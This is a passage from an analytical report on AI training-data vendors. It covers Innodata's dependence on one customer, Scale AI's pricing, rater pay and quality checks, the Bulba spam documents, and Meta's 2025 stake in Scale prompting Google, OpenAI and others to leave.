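Innodata became more dependent on its largest customer as it grew. One unnamed customer accounted for 48% of revenue in 2024 and 58% in 2025, according to the segment note in Innodata's filings. Innodata's *48% Full-Year Revenue Growth and Strong Q4 Results* (2026) reports that total revenue rose 48% in 2025 to $251.7 million. The customer's spending therefore rose from about $82 million to about $146 million. That increase accounted for nearly 80% of Innodata's growth for the year, while revenue from all other customers grew by about a fifth.

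By coincidence, the 2024 figure almost equals what Google had paid Appen the year before. The revenue had also grown very quickly. In a document for shareholders, Innodata (2025) described a customer whose first contract, in 2023, was worth up to $8.0 million, and whose business had reached an annual rate of about $135 million by February 2025. This is very probably the same customer. An annual rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so it doesn't guarantee that the work will continue.

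That distinction matters because of how Innodata is paid. According to the revenue note in its filings, Innodata's main division earns revenue mostly based on the quantity it delivers or the resources it uses, and fixed-fee agreements are not significant. Revenue therefore falls when the customer orders less, unless the contract guarantees a minimum.

The values that Innodata announces for new work may be forecasts rather than guaranteed revenue. In May 2026, Innodata's *Revenue Up 54% Year-Over-Year, Beats Consensus by 18%* (2026) reported a set of engagements with a large technology company that it expected "could generate approximately $51 million" that year. If the client had guaranteed a minimum, Innodata could have used a firmer verb than "could" and would have had good reason to tell investors about the guarantee.

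Even a growing account can lose work suddenly. In Innodata's *INOD Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, management said it had retired several post-training projects for its largest customer within one quarter. Post-training is the stage at which preference data and written answers shape a model's behaviour. The projects had brought in about $20 million a year, roughly 14% of what the customer spent in 2025. Innodata replaced them with new post-training work and with data for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from very large collections of material. The customer ended up spending more, but Innodata had to move many of the people involved to different work or find other people for the new projects.

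Innodata's revenue was $90.1 million in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it was 58% higher than a year earlier, and Innodata (2026) reported an adjusted gross margin of 49%. Third-quarter revenue was $95.6 million, up 53% on the year, according to Trader-Zeitung's *Präzisionsdaten für die Robotik! Innodatas Sprung in die physische Intelligenz!* (2026). Despite that annual increase, growth slowed during 2026, with third-quarter revenue only 6% higher than in the first quarter.

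Trader-Zeitung reports that a formerly small customer is now Innodata's largest, and that Innodata has won an $18 million follow-on order. *Profitable Growth vs. Mounting Losses* (Prior, 2026), an article for investors, adds that one programme is winding down, that two customers now provide most of the business, and that gross margins have narrowed. Management expects other work, including some for a large cloud company, to replace the lost revenue by early 2027. These secondary accounts are less reliable than Innodata's filings, but they agree that the company has moved from one dominant customer towards two.

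### Why one shrank and the other grew

The less dependent company suffered the collapse.

| | Appen, 2023 | Innodata, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Google | Unnamed |
| Share of revenue | 30% | 58% |
| Revenue from the customer | $82.8 million | About $146 million |
| Revenue from everyone else | $190.2 million | About $106 million |
| What followed | Google left on about 60 days' notice | Quarterly revenue grew by more than half on the year before |

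Client concentration therefore predicts the size of a change in a vendor's revenue better than its direction. When one customer accounts for 58% of a vendor's revenue, a 50% increase or cut in that customer's orders moves total revenue by 29%. The direction depends on the customer's plans, which the vendor often learns about late.

The two companies also sold different things. Much of Appen's work for Google was rating search results, an established service, and its other customers were already spending less. Its chief executive, Ryan Kolln, blamed the fall in revenue on customers adjusting to a fast-changing AI market and on the wider economic slowdown, according to Mehra. Innodata sold training data to a customer whose need for it was growing rapidly. Appen was losing money before Google left, whereas Innodata was profitable and had cash to spend on new kinds of work. It generated about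 $35.6 million in free cash flow in 2025, Prior reports.

Innodata's success does not prove that its data were better. A customer that increases its orders is presumably satisfied with some combination of price, speed and quality, but revenue alone is not enough to tell which of the three mattered. Google's departure also does not show that Appen's ratings were bad, since Google cited only its own strategy.

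Heavy dependence on a few large labs is normal in this business. Mercor, a vendor that supplies experts, receives 91% of its revenue from companies that build models. The labs that need the most human data are few and very large, so a vendor that avoids depending on them has to sell to much smaller customers.

### What a large client can demand

The clearest demand is for lower prices. In risk factors reproduced by TipRanks, Innodata warns investors that customers "generally expect to receive volume discounts" as they buy more, and that large ones may press for discounts beyond the agreed terms. A vendor that depends on one client may therefore have to accept less than the contract price to keep that client.

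Appen's figures for Google show how strong this pressure could be. A 10% discount would have cost Appen $8.3 million a year out of the $21.5 million it had left after paying raters. Refusing would have risked all of it. If Appen's only aim was to protect that money, it should have agreed whenever it thought a refusal had more than a 39% chance of ending the contract. There is no evidence that Google demanded such a discount, but it does seem to have paid low prices. Appen's overall gross margin was 40.3% in 2025, compared with the 26% it had earned from Google two years earlier. The comparison is approximate because the mix of work had changed and the definition of the margin may have too.

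A vendor that accepts a lower price has to cut costs to make up the difference, and most of its direct cost is raters' time. For every $100 Google paid, Appen spent about $74 on the crowd. To keep the same $26 after a 10% discount, Appen would have had to cut that spending by 13.5%, to $64. It could have lowered pay or reduced the time limit for a 15-minute task to about 13 minutes, and the raters might never have heard about the discount.

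A large client can also ask for speed. Innodata's main account grew roughly seventeenfold in about two years, from a contract of up to $8.0 million to an annual rate of $135 million. Innodata promotes its ability to expand quickly, which is useful to a lab in a hurry. But a vendor that recruits at this pace has less time to test applicants and fewer experienced raters to review each newcomer's work. Innodata may have managed this well, but investors cannot tell because its accounts contain no error rates.

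The client's changes of plan also affect how the vendor staffs its projects. When a lab pauses a project, the vendor must either pay people to wait or let them go and later recruit and train others. This choice was harder for Appen in 2025 because it didn't know when large projects would resume. Contractors cost little to let go, which is one reason vendors use so many of them. Yet Appen's spending on project employees rose 66% between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its spending on crowd workers rose 6%. If the project employees have more secure jobs than the contractors, Appen will keep more of its skilled workers between orders, but it will also lose more money when an expected order doesn't arrive.

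### Whether a large buyer can insist on quality

Arguably, a vendor's dependence on one large client is good for its data. Unlike a small buyer, a large repeat buyer can afford its own reviewers and direct comparisons between vendors, and it learns over many batches which vendors' data help its models. Most importantly, it can threaten to take away a large share of the vendor's income, which should discourage managers from saving money on checking.

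The argument is sound, but the threat protects only the quality that the buyer measures. If a client tracks how many ratings arrive each day and how often raters agree, a dependent vendor will work hard to keep both numbers high. It has little reason to tell the client that a time limit prevents fact-checking, because fixing the problem would mean fewer ratings or a higher price, and a rival might promise to keep to the limit. According to Stackhouse, raters who see the problem can report it only through a comment box.

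The threat also loses force if the client might leave anyway. Suppose that a client has a 5% chance each year of leaving for reasons unrelated to quality, and that poor work adds another 10 percentage points. The relationship will last about 6.7 years on average (1 ÷ 0.15) with poor work and 20 years (1 ÷ 0.05) with good work, so careful checking is worth about 13 more years of profit. If the chance of leaving for unrelated reasons is instead 30%, the averages are 2.5 years with poor work and 3.3 with good work, and the same effort is worth only ten more months. These figures are invented, and the risk is held constant from year to year, but they show that a buyer that drops suppliers abruptly for reasons unrelated to quality has less power to reward good work.

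Appen's experience fits the less favourable case. Google gave notice after two months of improving results and named no fault that Appen could correct. Seventeen months later, Google was preparing to leave Scale AI as well, after Meta agreed to buy a large stake in that company. In both cases, the stated or reported reason was something other than data quality. A vendor could reasonably conclude from this that it should earn what it can from a large client while the orders last.

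A buyer could change that calculation by committing to a minimum volume for a year or more, provided the work passes a check the vendor cannot predict. The vendor would then know that careful work secured its income, and could afford to train raters and keep them. The buyer would have less freedom to change its plans, which matters because the kind of data that is useful can change within a quarter. Innodata's customer dropped work worth $20 million a year and moved on to other projects almost at once. If it had committed to a year's supply of the old data, it would have had to keep paying for it.

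## Scale AI before the Meta deal: marked-up labour and quality checks

Scale AI, founded in San Francisco in 2016, grew larger than Appen and Innodata combined in much the same business. It paid raters to produce labels, comparisons and written answers, then sold their work for more than it paid them. This was still its main business in June 2025, when Meta agreed to buy 49% of the company. Scale relied on software to assign and check the work, and it recruited raters very quickly.

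### From cents to $100

Scale's first large customers were developing self-driving cars. Companies such as Lyft and Toyota sent it video and lidar scans (three-dimensional laser measurements), and Scale marked the cars, pedestrians and traffic lights in them. Scale AI's *Scale Rapid*, a page for its self-service product, lists starting prices for this kind of work. TrustRadius' *Scale Rapid Pricing Overview* adds the price for lidar.

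| Material | Base price | Price of each annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 2¢ | 6¢ |
| Video frame | 13¢ | 3¢ |
| Text task | 5¢ | 3¢ |
| Document | 2¢ | 7¢ |
| Lidar sequence | 50¢ | 15¢ |

An image with ten objects to outline therefore cost at least 62 cents. Large customers negotiated their own prices, and Sacra's analyst profile *Scale AI* describes annual volume commitments with discounts. Sawhney, Maini and Burch (2025) report in an investor profile, also titled *Scale AI*, that the most expensive service came with service-level targets for quality. Not Boring, a newsletter whose author had invested in Scale, reported in 2021 that Scale could charge more than its rivals for meeting tighter targets.

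Because Scale charged per item, it could keep the savings when software made raters faster. Scale's models labelled the easy parts of an image first and left the difficult parts to people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rater on $2 an hour needs six minutes to outline ten objects unaided and two minutes to correct the model's outlines. The labour cost of the 62-cent image falls from 20 cents to about 7. Under an hourly contract, the customer would have received that saving. Not Boring says that Scale did lower its prices over the two years to 2021 while its margins rose, so customers received part of the savings.

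Scale helped OpenAI train the language model GPT-2 as early as 2019. According to Sacra, Scale's car business began to decline in mid-2022, when investment in self-driving fell, and orders from chatbot developers surged in 2023. *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation* (Goldman, 2024), an article in Fortune, reports that generative AI accounted for 90% of Scale's business by May 2024 and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere as customers.

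These customers wanted chemists, lawyers and poets to write answers, explain their reasoning and compare models' replies. Reuters reported a top price of $100 for one such annotation, 1,250 times the starting price of an image with one outlined object. Nobody has published Scale's average price.

### Revenue and gross margin

Scale was private, so its revenue is known only from leaks, company statements and estimates, which at first sight contradict each other.

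Reuters' figure of $870 million for Scale's 2024 revenue is the best available, since The Information, a technology news site, found about the same number in documents shown to investors. Early that year, Scale had told prospective investors to expect more than $1 billion. It missed both that forecast and its profit target.

Higher figures mostly measure something other than a year's revenue. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told Goldman in May 2024 that annual recurring revenue would reach $1.4 billion by the end of the year. This was a forecast of an annual rate, not of revenue for the year. A Scale spokesperson quoted by the investment firm BOND said that revenue grew 160% in 2024 and that the company secured more than $1.5 billion in new business, which presumably means orders, some of them for later years. Kourabi and Patel's estimate of over $1.4 billion for 2024 may come from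 Wang's forecast or the new-business figure.

The estimates for 2023 can be reconciled in a similar way. Growth of 160% to $870 million implies revenue of about $335 million in 2023, less than half of Sacra's $760 million, but Sacra's figure is again an annual rate. The Information reported sales of almost $400 million in the first half of 2024, nearly four times those of a year earlier. A company growing that fast could take in $335 million during 2023 and end the year at an annual rate of $760 million. The same figures show that growth then slowed sharply, with sales of only about $470 million in the second half of 2024.

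Evidence on gross margin is weaker. Sacra estimates that Scale's markup on labour gave it a gross margin of at least 50%, and Sawhney and colleagues write that it was "thought to be" 50–60%, but neither cites a document. Weinberg's *The Fuzzy Math Behind Scale AI's Valuation* allows a partial check. Investors valued Scale at $13.8 billion in May 2024, which Weinberg says was more than 25 times its expected gross profit for the year, so expected gross profit was below $552 million. If Scale expected revenue of at least $1 billion, its expected margin was below about 55%.

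A margin of roughly half is therefore a fair guess. It is far above the 26% that Appen earned on its work for Google, and well below the 78% that Weinberg reports for Databricks, a software company. At that margin, Scale would have had $50 to cover the direct cost of a $100 annotation. Goldman found job listings offering Scale's specialists about $30 to $60 an hour, so $50 would buy 50 to 100 minutes of a specialist's time, or less if it also had to cover reviewers' time.

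### Two platforms and unpaid preparation

Scale recruited most of its raters through two subsidiaries. Remotasks supplied cheap labour for image work, much of it from Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. *How Alexandr Wang Turned An Army Of Clickworkers*, a Forbes profile (Cai, 2023), put Scale's workforce in the hundreds of thousands. Outlier came later and recruited graduates, professionals and speakers of particular languages.

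The Tynan Files, a newsletter, quotes a report that Filipino freelancers' pay on Remotasks fell from $10 a task on some projects to less than one cent. It also notes that Fairwork, an Oxford University project that rates gig employers, gave Remotasks one point out of ten in 2023 and none for fair pay. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Remotasks often paid late. In a statement quoted by Goldman, Scale said that late payments were "exceedingly rare" and that it kept improving the pay system.

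Outlier's rates were higher but changed from project to project, and preparation was often unpaid. Workers in five countries told AlgorithmWatch, for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that they received little or nothing for training and meetings. A language specialist in Portugal earned roughly the minimum wage for paid hours, and said that counting the time spent on training and meetings would bring the hourly rate below the minimum. Someone who worked 30 hours at $30 an hour and spent another ten on unpaid training would earn $22.50 an hour overall.

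Unpaid preparation affects the data as well as the raters, because instructions for expert work are long and a rater who reads them carefully without pay earns less per hour than one who skims. A vendor that spends almost nothing on training can also admit far more people than it needs and keep them waiting for the next urgent order. Inc. (2024), a business magazine, found that Outlier was advertising hundreds of openings while some contractors complained of not being paid at all.

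Former workers sued Scale in December 2024 and January 2025, alleging that it underpaid them and misclassified them as contractors, according to Wikipedia's *Scale AI*. The US Labor Department dropped its inquiry into Scale's pay practices in May 2025, so there is no official finding on how much time went unpaid.

### How Scale checked the work

Scale's quality system grew out of labelling images, where a computer can do much of the checking. One common test is intersection over union, which divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover. Suppose a car fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the rater's square sits ten pixels too far to the right. The squares share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, for a score of 0.82, which would pass if the threshold were 0.8.

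Sawhney and colleagues describe how a project ran on Rapid. The customer wrote instructions and sent a small calibration batch, which went through fewer checks and served mainly to reveal unclear instructions. The customer then corrected some of the results and turned them into examples and golden questions. After that, the large production batch began, with training for raters and periodic tests of their accuracy.

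Scale's software also used confidence scores to set the level of human review for each item, according to a company product page. Sacra says that Scale's models helped choose the raters for each project. On an archived page, Scale AI promised that combining human review with statistical checks would give over 95% accuracy on driving data.

The system is much harder to apply to expert writing. No formula measures the overlap between two explanations of a chemistry problem, and a golden question helps little when a good answer can take many forms. The reviewer has to know the subject and follow the argument, which may take nearly as long as writing the answer. Scale therefore depended more on choosing the right people at the start and on reviewers who could recognise bad work.

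The person who passes an entry test may not be the one who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms, including Outlier. Scale adjusts pay to the local cost of living, which probably adds to the demand, because a European account gives someone in a poorer country access to higher rates. The buyer also gets any test results attached to the account.

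In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Scale's monitoring of raters. It alleged that Outlier runs up to 19 trackers, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and repeatedly demands identity documents and video of workers' faces (Bot Mutiny, *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance*, 2026). Scale rejected the allegations and said that it discloses these practices and contributors agree to them (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026). No regulator has yet found wrongdoing. Such tracking can help show who did a task and whether they pasted in the answer, but it can't show whether the answer is right.

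### The Bulba documents

The most detailed evidence of these checks under strain comes from a project for Google. In June 2025 the magazine Inc. published internal Scale documents about "Bulba Experts", a programme that helped train the chatbot now called Gemini. The report was Blum's *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with "spammy behavior"*. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* gives a hostile but detailed summary of it.

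Bulba was supposed to employ specialists in relevant fields. The documents, which cover March 2023 to April 2024, describe a lot of what Scale called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". The GPT-generated text was especially bad value for Google, which was paying for human reasoning and could have generated a chatbot's itself for almost nothing.

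Former contractors explained how this could happen. A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved submissions, said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. Another former contributor said Scale "just hired everybody who could breathe". Many spammers got paid, and some whom Scale had removed came back by using a VPN to disguise their location.

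The queue manager also said that Scale's allocations team, which assigned people to projects, once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team, and that there were too few people to catch them. As an illustration, if each spammer submitted ten tasks a day and a reviewer needed five minutes per task, reading everything would take about 667 hours a day, or 83 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. With only 20 reviewers, more than three quarters of the tasks would go unread. According to Sawhney and colleagues, Scale had laid off a fifth of its own staff in January 2023, two months before the period covered by the documents. It is unknown whether those cuts reduced the number of people checking Bulba.

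Scale's countermeasures were crude. Supervisors were told to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to recognise text written by ChatGPT. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions are machine-written, and that the detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the human ones. It would catch 80 machine-written submissions, miss 20, and wrongly flag 45 human ones. At those rates, a supervisor who removed everyone the program flagged would lose many honest raters.

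Memos and guidelines also called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This was quick and required no judgment of anyone's work, but it excluded careful raters along with careless ones, and a dishonest rater could get around it with a VPN.

Scale's spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed Scale had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". This is a reasonable reading of part of the evidence. Scale would have had no reason to write memos about spam if it ignored it, and the documents describe what contributors submitted, which is not necessarily what Google received. But Scale did not say how much spam it caught, and the former queue manager's account suggests that some got through. Landymore wonders whether the spam explains mistakes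 in Google's AI search summaries, but there is no evidence that it does.

### The exposed project files

In the same month, Business Insider reported that anyone with the link could open a second set of documents, at least 85 Google Docs containing thousands of pages about Scale's work for customers including Google, Meta and xAI. Some were instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. Other files contained raters' names and private email addresses, described some raters as high-quality and others as suspected cheats, and recorded disputes about pay. Outsiders could also edit some of the files.

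Scale replied that it was investigating thoroughly, had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems, and remained committed to protecting confidential information. Business Insider found no sign that anyone had broken into Scale's systems, and the publicly shared documents could be read without a break-in.

The files confirm that Scale relied partly on informal lists to sort and remove raters. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the data, because they do not show how often the suspicions about raters were right or how many bad answers reached customers. The open links are consistent with a company recruiting in a hurry. A new rater can read a public document immediately, without anyone setting up an account and permissions, and nobody has to revoke access when the rater leaves. This was convenient for Scale, but its customers bore most of the risk that a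 competitor would read their instructions.

### Why fast recruiting pays

A vendor working to a deadline loses revenue immediately if it has too few raters, while the cost of having the wrong raters comes later, if at all for some of it. For example, a lab might pay $50 each for up to 10,000 items delivered by the end of the month, with the vendor making $25 on each before any rework.

| | Careful vetting | Open door |
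|---|---|---|
| Items delivered | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Profit before rework | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Bad items | 300 (5%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Bad items the lab notices | 150 | 1,000 |
| Cost of redoing them, at $25 each | $3,750 | $25,000 |
| Profit | $146,250 | $225,000 |

With these invented figures, the vendor earns $78,750 more from the open door than from careful vetting, even though a fifth of the work is bad. Having to redo bad work would not by itself make the vendor more careful, since the open door would still earn more if the lab noticed every bad item. The risk of losing the customer might. If future orders are worth $1 million in profit, careful vetting becomes more profitable once the open door raises the chance of losing those orders by about eight percentage points.

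People inside the vendor may not weigh these costs together. If the allocations team had to fill Bulba quickly and the queue managers had to clean up afterwards, the allocations team could meet its target by making the queue managers' job impossible. The queue manager's account of 800 spammers fits this, but it is one person's recollection, and no published document sets out the allocations team's targets.

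The Bulba documents show that many unsuitable people got in and that Scale was trying to remove them after they had started work. When small businesses complained that they had not been paid for Bulba Ice, a Remotasks project with a similar name, a Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the response to the recruitment drive had overwhelmed the company.

Other evidence is only suggestive. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a post on the sociologist Antonio Casilli's blog, cites an investigation by the Kenyan outlet Africa Uncensored which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages. The post argues that Scale hired the experts to impress investors. They could also have sat idle because Scale was keeping a reserve for urgent orders, or because customers' needs suddenly changed. Scale gave a similar explanation, a "shift in business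 strategy", when it dropped more than 1,000 project contractors by email, according to The Daily Dot's *AI firm fires 1,000 contractors*. Scale also asked Mercor to find it engineers in 2024, which suggests that its own pool lacked people with the right skills.

No public document shows that Scale lost an order because of problems with Bulba. According to Reuters' sources, Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and before the Meta deal it planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Google may have judged the data good enough, missed the faults, or had no other supplier of that size. But it had been looking for additional vendors for more than a year, starting around the time the Bulba documents end or earlier. Using several vendors is also normal, prudent practice for a buyer of that size, and Reuters' sources did not connect the search to spam.

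## Meta's stake in Scale AI and the customers who left

In June 2025 Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within a week, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were reportedly leaving Scale or pulling back. All four compete with Meta in AI, and a vendor sees a good deal of its customers' unreleased work. Until then Scale had been neutral, in that none of the labs it served owned a large part of it.

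### The terms of the deal

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, according to *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI* (Nolan, 2025). Shortly before the deal closed, *Meta to Pay Nearly $15 Billion for Scale AI Stake* (Weinberg) gave a figure of $14.8 billion, citing two unnamed sources who said the cash would go to Scale's existing shareholders. The lower price values the whole company at about $29 billion, compared with $13.8 billion a year earlier.

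The shareholders therefore received more for 49% of Scale than investors had recently valued the whole company at. They would have come out ahead of that valuation even if every other lab had left and the remaining 51% had become worthless. Fear of losing customers may encourage a vendor's managers to maintain quality, but it gave Scale's owners little reason to turn down this offer.

Meta's stake carries no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and a Scale spokesperson told CNBC the same. However, an unnamed person familiar with the terms, cited in Newcomer's *Wang Sells But Keeps Control of Scale AI*, said that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously controlled Scale. Both accounts could be true, in which case Meta would have no votes of its own, but one of its senior executives would have a large share of them.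 Wang also stayed on Scale's board, Nolan reports, and directors normally see information about a company's main customers.

Meta reportedly promised to keep buying from Scale as well. A person who worked on the deal told Forbes that Meta would pay at least $450 million a year for five years, or over half of its annual AI spending, whichever was lower, according to a summary on TipRanks. "AI spending" presumably means spending on the kind of data work that Scale sells. Half of everything Meta spends on AI, including chips and data centres, would never be the lower figure. On that reading, the minimum payment is

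minimum = the lower of $450 million and s × Meta's yearly spending on data work

where s is a share somewhat above one half.

The promise is worth up to $2.25 billion over the five years. The yearly maximum of $450 million is three times what Google spent with Scale in 2024 and about half of Scale's total revenue that year. But Meta owes less if it buys less data overall. If it spent $600 million a year on such work, it would owe Scale a little over $300 million, and if it spent $200 million, a little over $100 million. Meta would owe the full amount only if its yearly spending approached $900 million.

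Forbes' source did not mention any quality condition. Individual orders may still have acceptance tests, but Scale can expect Meta's business up to the minimum even if its data are not the best available. Meta's 49% stake also gives it a financial reason to accept somewhat worse data from Scale. If Scale's gross margin is about half, as outside estimates suggest, each dollar Meta spends there produces about 50 cents of gross profit, of which roughly 25 cents in effect belongs to Meta. Scale's overheads reduce this benefit, but Meta gets nothing back from a dollar spent with another vendor.

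### What a vendor can learn from a lab's tasks

Five sources told Reuters that Meta's competitors worried about exposing their research priorities and plans. These competitors had often given Scale proprietary data and prototype products for its raters to work on.

A vendor can infer what a lab is working on from even a simple order. A lab that suddenly asks for 5,000 tax returns with worked solutions is probably training a model to do accounting. The instructions describe how the lab wants its model to behave, usually in more detail than it publishes. Rubrics and difficult tasks show where the current model fails, since a lab has little reason to pay for examples of what the model already does well. When raters compare replies from an unreleased model, the vendor can judge how good that model is before the public can, and can see from successive batches how fast it is improving.

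Scale had held secrets like these for years while serving several competing labs. Leaking them would have lost it customers and brought little gain. After the deal, Meta owned part of Scale and stood to benefit from those secrets.

Contracts can forbid a vendor to share files, but they do little about what its employees remember. *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (Forbes, 2026) reports that Wang took roughly ten Scale employees to Meta. Depending on their old jobs, they could know which kinds of data Google had found worth buying, even if they obeyed every confidentiality clause.

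Scale's new interim chief executive, Jason Droege, tried to reassure customers by saying of Meta, "There's no preferential access that they have to anything," in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). He added that Meta had been a customer since 2019 and would get the same support as any other. Customers could not easily check this. Scale could have offered each lab a separate team and let an outside auditor inspect its file-access records, but its habit of sharing client documents through open links would have made even that promise harder to believe.

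If its secrets are valuable enough, a lab can have good reason to leave a vendor over a small risk of a leak, even if the alternatives are considerably more expensive or worse. Suppose moving $200 million of work to other vendors costs 10% more, or $20 million, and a leak would cost the lab $1 billion in lost advantage. Moving is then worth it if staying adds more than a 2% chance of a leak. The 10% and the $1 billion are invented for illustration.

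### Google

Google was Scale's largest customer and potentially its largest loss, as it had planned to spend $200 million with Scale in 2025. After news of the deal broke, Google held talks with several of Scale's competitors within the week and sought to move all its key contracts away from Scale, according to Reuters' sources. Google declined to comment, so the spending figure and the plan to leave both come from unnamed sources, five of whom described the plan.

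Google had planned to increase its spending with Scale by a third, so it is unlikely that it was about to leave anyway. Its earlier search for additional vendors might suggest that it was unhappy with Scale, but a buyer whose total need for data is growing quickly can look for new vendors while spending more with its current one.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the four known to have confirmed leaving. It said it had started to leave before Meta invested.

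The day after Meta announced the deal, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference in Paris that the company would keep working with Scale. She argued that labs would slow innovation if they froze out suppliers over acquisitions. Less than a week later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out and said Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Over the previous six to 12 months, OpenAI had decided it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, because it was building models that reason at length and agents that carry out tasks.

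The two statements are awkward together but not quite contradictory, because a company can still be working with a supplier it is gradually dropping. Reuters' sources supported the spokesperson's timing, saying that OpenAI had pulled back several months earlier, and Metz notes that Forbes had reported the same. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reports that OpenAI also denied its decision had anything to do with Meta gaining access to its trade secrets. The denial is plausible for the original decision to reduce the work. It is harder to believe that the deal had no influence on the decision to end the work completely, given how quickly OpenAI's public position changed.

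### Microsoft and xAI

The evidence is weaker for Microsoft and xAI. Reuters reported that Microsoft was backing away from Scale but did not give an amount, and Microsoft declined to comment. One source said xAI was looking to leave, and xAI did not respond. By November, several news organisations had reported that xAI had paused its work with Scale, according to CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky*.

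Microsoft kept some ties to Scale. In a review of its year, Scale AI (2026) named Microsoft as a partner on a Pentagon planning project, and both Microsoft and Google Cloud as partners for government work in the Gulf. In these projects, the companies help Scale deliver software to someone else. A lab can do that without showing Scale how it trains its models, so the partnerships don't indicate that either company still bought training data from Scale.

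### Rivalry or quality

Rivalry with Meta explains Google's move away from Scale better than poor data quality does. Google had planned to spend more with Scale but changed course within days of the news, and it wanted to move all its main contracts, not just those where the data had been poor. Quality problems like those in the Bulba documents had existed since at least 2023 and had not stopped Google from buying. Reuters' sources also expected Scale's government and self-driving customers, which had little reason to fear Meta, to stay. But those customers bought different products, so this is only weak evidence about the data Scale sold to labs.

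For OpenAI, how well Scale met its needs seems to have mattered more. An unnamed source told Metz that OpenAI had come to rely on newer vendors such as Mercor, which specialises in finding experts. Scale had also been recruiting people with doctorates and other advanced qualifications, but OpenAI evidently found other vendors better at it.

In August 2025, TechCrunch reported that researchers at Meta preferred other vendors to Scale. If the report is right, their preference is hard to explain by rivalry, because Meta had no reason to fear that Scale would leak its secrets to Meta. The deal also gave Meta a financial incentive to use Scale. The preference therefore suggests that at least some of Scale's data was worse or less suitable than what its competitors offered.

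TechRepublic raises the exposed Google Docs as another reason for customers to leave. The files would have added to any lab's worries about secrecy, but neither Reuters' sources nor OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned them.

The two causes can also work together. A lab that is only slightly dissatisfied with a vendor may stay for years, because switching is a nuisance and every vendor has faults. Once the lab also worries about ownership, its old complaints make it easier to leave. This still discourages vendors from improving their checking, because better work by raters and reviewers might have kept more of OpenAI's business but could not have made Scale neutral again.

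### How quickly the work moved

Labs order work one project at a time, so a customer like Google can leave by placing its next orders with another vendor. A lab that uses several vendors already has general contracts with them.

Several of Scale's contractors found few or no projects on their dashboards almost immediately after the company paused work for Meta's competitors, according to VnExpress, a Vietnamese news site. One who had worked on a Google project said work had been "extremely scarce for most of us" and might now have stopped almost completely.

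A lab that leaves a vendor quickly protects its secrets, but the move can lower the quality of its data for a while. Raters who have spent months on a project know its instructions and the edge cases people disagree about. Unless the new vendor recruits the same raters, it has to train others, and the lab has to review their early work closely. Lambert describes a smaller contract in which the first weeks were spent largely on calibration. A lab moving much more work at once would have to repeat this calibration across many projects, probably while competing with other labs for the same vendors and raters.

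### What Scale's competitors said they gained

Competing vendors soon described the departures as good for their business. Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of Turing, told Reuters that neutrality was "no longer optional, it's essential". Manu Sharma of Labelbox predicted that customers leaving Scale would probably bring his company "hundreds of millions" in extra revenue by the end of the year. Garrett Lord of Handshake said that demand had "tripled overnight". Brendan Foody of Mercor told Forbes of a "huge influx of demand", as quoted by TechRepublic.

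All four were selling to the labs that were looking for new vendors, and none cited a signed contract to Reuters or Forbes. Labelbox's forecast looks especially ambitious. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, so roughly $100 million remained for the second half. Even $200 million of former Scale business in six months would equal 46% of Scale's average half-year revenue in 2024, which included money from Meta and the US government. Labelbox may have been counting orders that would bring in revenue later.

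Handshake, a careers network for students and graduates, noticed that Scale and similar companies were using its site to find PhDs, and in January 2025 it began supplying PhDs to labs itself. Newcomer reports that Handshake expected this business to reach an annual rate of nearly $100 million by the end of the year. The new business was already growing quickly, so Scale's former customers can explain only part of that forecast.

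The demand that vendors report can also grow faster than the work available. If a lab with a $10 million project asks four vendors for quotes, each can truthfully report a new $10 million enquiry. Together they would report $40 million, although the lab intends to spend only $10 million.

Vendors that advertise neutrality cannot easily guarantee it. A vendor that no lab owns could later accept an offer like Meta's, and the price Meta paid gave other founders reason to hope for one. A lab could ask for a contract clause that lets it leave, recover its files and stop the vendor from reassigning the staff on its projects if a competitor buys a large stake in the vendor. This would limit the damage, but the vendor's managers would still know whatever they had already learned.

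### Bringing the work in-house

A lab can avoid the problem of vendor neutrality by employing raters itself. Foody told Reuters that many labs now wanted to do this to keep their data secure. He had an interest in saying so, because Mercor sells technology for recruiting and vetting raters. A more recent report, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026), also describes the biggest labs as doing more data work in-house, but gives no numbers.

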